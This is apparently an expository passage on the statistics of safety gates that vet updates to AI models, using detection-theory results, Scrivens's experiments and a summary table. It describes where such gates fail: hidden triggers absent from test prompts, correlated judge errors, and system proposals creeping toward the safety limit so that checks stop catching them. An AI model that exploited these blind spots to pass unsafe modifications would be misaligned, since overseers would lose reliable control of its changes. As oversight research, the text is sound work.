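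Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. The distance between two batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. Suppose a feature appears in 45% of human posts and 55% of AI-written ones, so the distance is 0.1. A detector that counts this feature has an AUC of 0.55 with one post and about 0.92 with 100.

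Their theorem puts the number of texts required on the order of ln(1/(1 − AUC))/TV². This estimate is too high for some pairs of distributions because TV alone does not determine the sample size.

In one of their experiments, a simple detector's AUC rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise the AUC only to about 81%. The researchers had also retrained the detector on pairs of texts, which may explain part of the gain.

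Sadasivan and colleagues answered that the extra samples may not exist or may not be independent. For example, a teacher cannot reasonably ask a student for several essays per assignment, and sentences in one document tend to be correlated. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) covers the one-text bound and the reply.

Both sides had correct mathematics, and the answer depends on how many texts the detector can get from one source. A teacher with a single essay is in much the same position as the gate in Scrivens's theorem. A platform with thousands of posts from one account is closer to the laboratory, which can always get another response from its updated assistant.

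### Where more responses stop helping

The logarithmic sample size depends on a fixed gap between safe and unsafe modifications. Real modifications can lie arbitrarily close to the limit, so no finite number of responses is enough to sort every one correctly. Suppose the laboratory wants to accept at most 5% of models with a 3% rate. It needs roughly 800 responses to accept half of the models with a 2% rate, and roughly 80,000 to accept half of those with a 2.9% rate.

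The gate can still reject models close to the limit. If its threshold lets a model exactly at the limit pass with probability δ, models further over the limit pass less often. Both of Scrivens's conditions then hold with a number of responses that grows only logarithmically, as long as a fixed share of safe modifications stays at least Δ inside the limit. If the system's proposals keep moving closer to the limit, that many responses will no longer be enough, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

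In Scrivens's experiments, for example, the safety margin of a simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten successive balls in a representative run. Measuring the final margin by sampling would take about 2,100 times as many samples as measuring the first. Scrivens expects margins to shrink whenever a system optimises towards a constraint. Without the obstacles, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61, but in that test "safe" meant keeping the average reward above a set level, so improving the reward also increased the margin.

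If the test prompts never trigger the unsafe behaviour, Δ is zero. The formula then gives TPR = δ for every m, so the gate accepts safe and unsafe modifications equally often. Srivastava's bound for hidden triggers falls to zero as m grows if any fixed share of test inputs, however small, meets the trigger condition. But for any fixed m, the bound approaches its full value as that share approaches zero.

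Correlation between responses can also limit the evidence. If every pair of responses has a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of them provides only as much evidence as 1/ρ independent responses. New prompts remove the correlation that comes from repeating a prompt, but not the correlation from an error that affects all of a model's responses. For example, the judge's error might vary slightly with each update's style, shifting the visible rate by about half a percentage point in either direction. The resulting ρ is about 0.0013, and even a ρ this small limits the laboratory to the equivalent of about 780 independent responses. Rates of 2% and 3% can then never be more than two standard deviations apart, and a gate with a false acceptance rate of one in a million accepts at most 0.3% of unchanged models.

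Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect for dependent texts. The number of texts they require includes a term that grows with the number of texts on the same topic. If all the texts share one topic and the dependence is strong enough, this term grows faster than the collection, so adding more texts never meets the requirement.

Some features can be sampled only once. The 13 summary statistics in Scrivens's classifier experiments include the sizes of the weight matrices and the average, smallest and largest parameter. Computing them again gives the same numbers, so m stays at 1. The gate has to use other evidence, most obviously the modified system's behaviour.

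Scrivens tested three gates that run the modified controller before deciding. With short trial runs, all three let unsafe modifications through. When they could use the full safety test, two of the three accepted no unsafe modifications in 200 steps. This is partly true by definition, because the same test determined which modifications counted as safe. The theory assumes that running the full test every time is impractical, but on this small controller it took 0.41 seconds, so testing 1,000 modifications would take about seven minutes. A laboratory whose full test requires 3,000 paid judgements has a much better reason to look for a cheaper gate.

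A proven safe region around the reference model reduces the number of tests needed but does not eliminate them. In Scrivens's first run with a language model, each of the 42 tests used ten prompts, and ten clean responses rule out only failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. Splitting a 5% error budget among the 42 tests raises that figure to about 49%. Like any other gate that makes a long series of decisions, this one would need larger samples as the decisions accumulate.

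### From the situation to the limit

Several limits can apply to the same gate. A larger sample does not correct for test prompts that cannot reveal the behaviour or a judge that treats the updates differently, so the laboratory should check for both problems before collecting more responses.

The table shows what the laboratory gets from 3,000 responses and what it would gain by doubling that number. The row for a long series assumes 100 updates, 3,000 responses per update, and a 5% error budget for the whole series.

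| Situation | Limit that binds | With 3,000 responses | With 6,000 responses | What to change instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update, known kind of change | Overlap between the two models' responses | About 4% false alarms and 4% misses for a rise from 2% to 3% | Both errors under 1% | Use a judge with fewer false positives, and one response per prompt |
| Rare failure | About 3/m after m clean responses | Rules out rates above 0.1% | Rules out rates above 0.05% | Sample where failures are more likely |
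| Unknown kind of change | √k/ε² for k possible outputs and a distance of ε | Detects a distance of 0.1 across about 1,160 equally likely categories | About 4,600 categories | Choose features to test, or read token probabilities |
| Long series of updates | Error budget shared among all the tests | Rules out rates above 0.25% for each update | Rules out rates above 0.13% | Use fresh prompts and a fixed limit on risk |
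| Learned gate | Number of labelled modifications, especially unsafe ones | About one label | About two labels | Use a simpler score, or test each update directly |
| Fixed features | Overlap between the features of safe and unsafe modifications | The ceiling stays where it is | No gain | Collect fresh responses, find better features or prove a region safe |
| Behaviour missing from the test prompts | An error floor that does not depend on m | No evidence about the behaviour | No gain | Draw prompts from real traffic |
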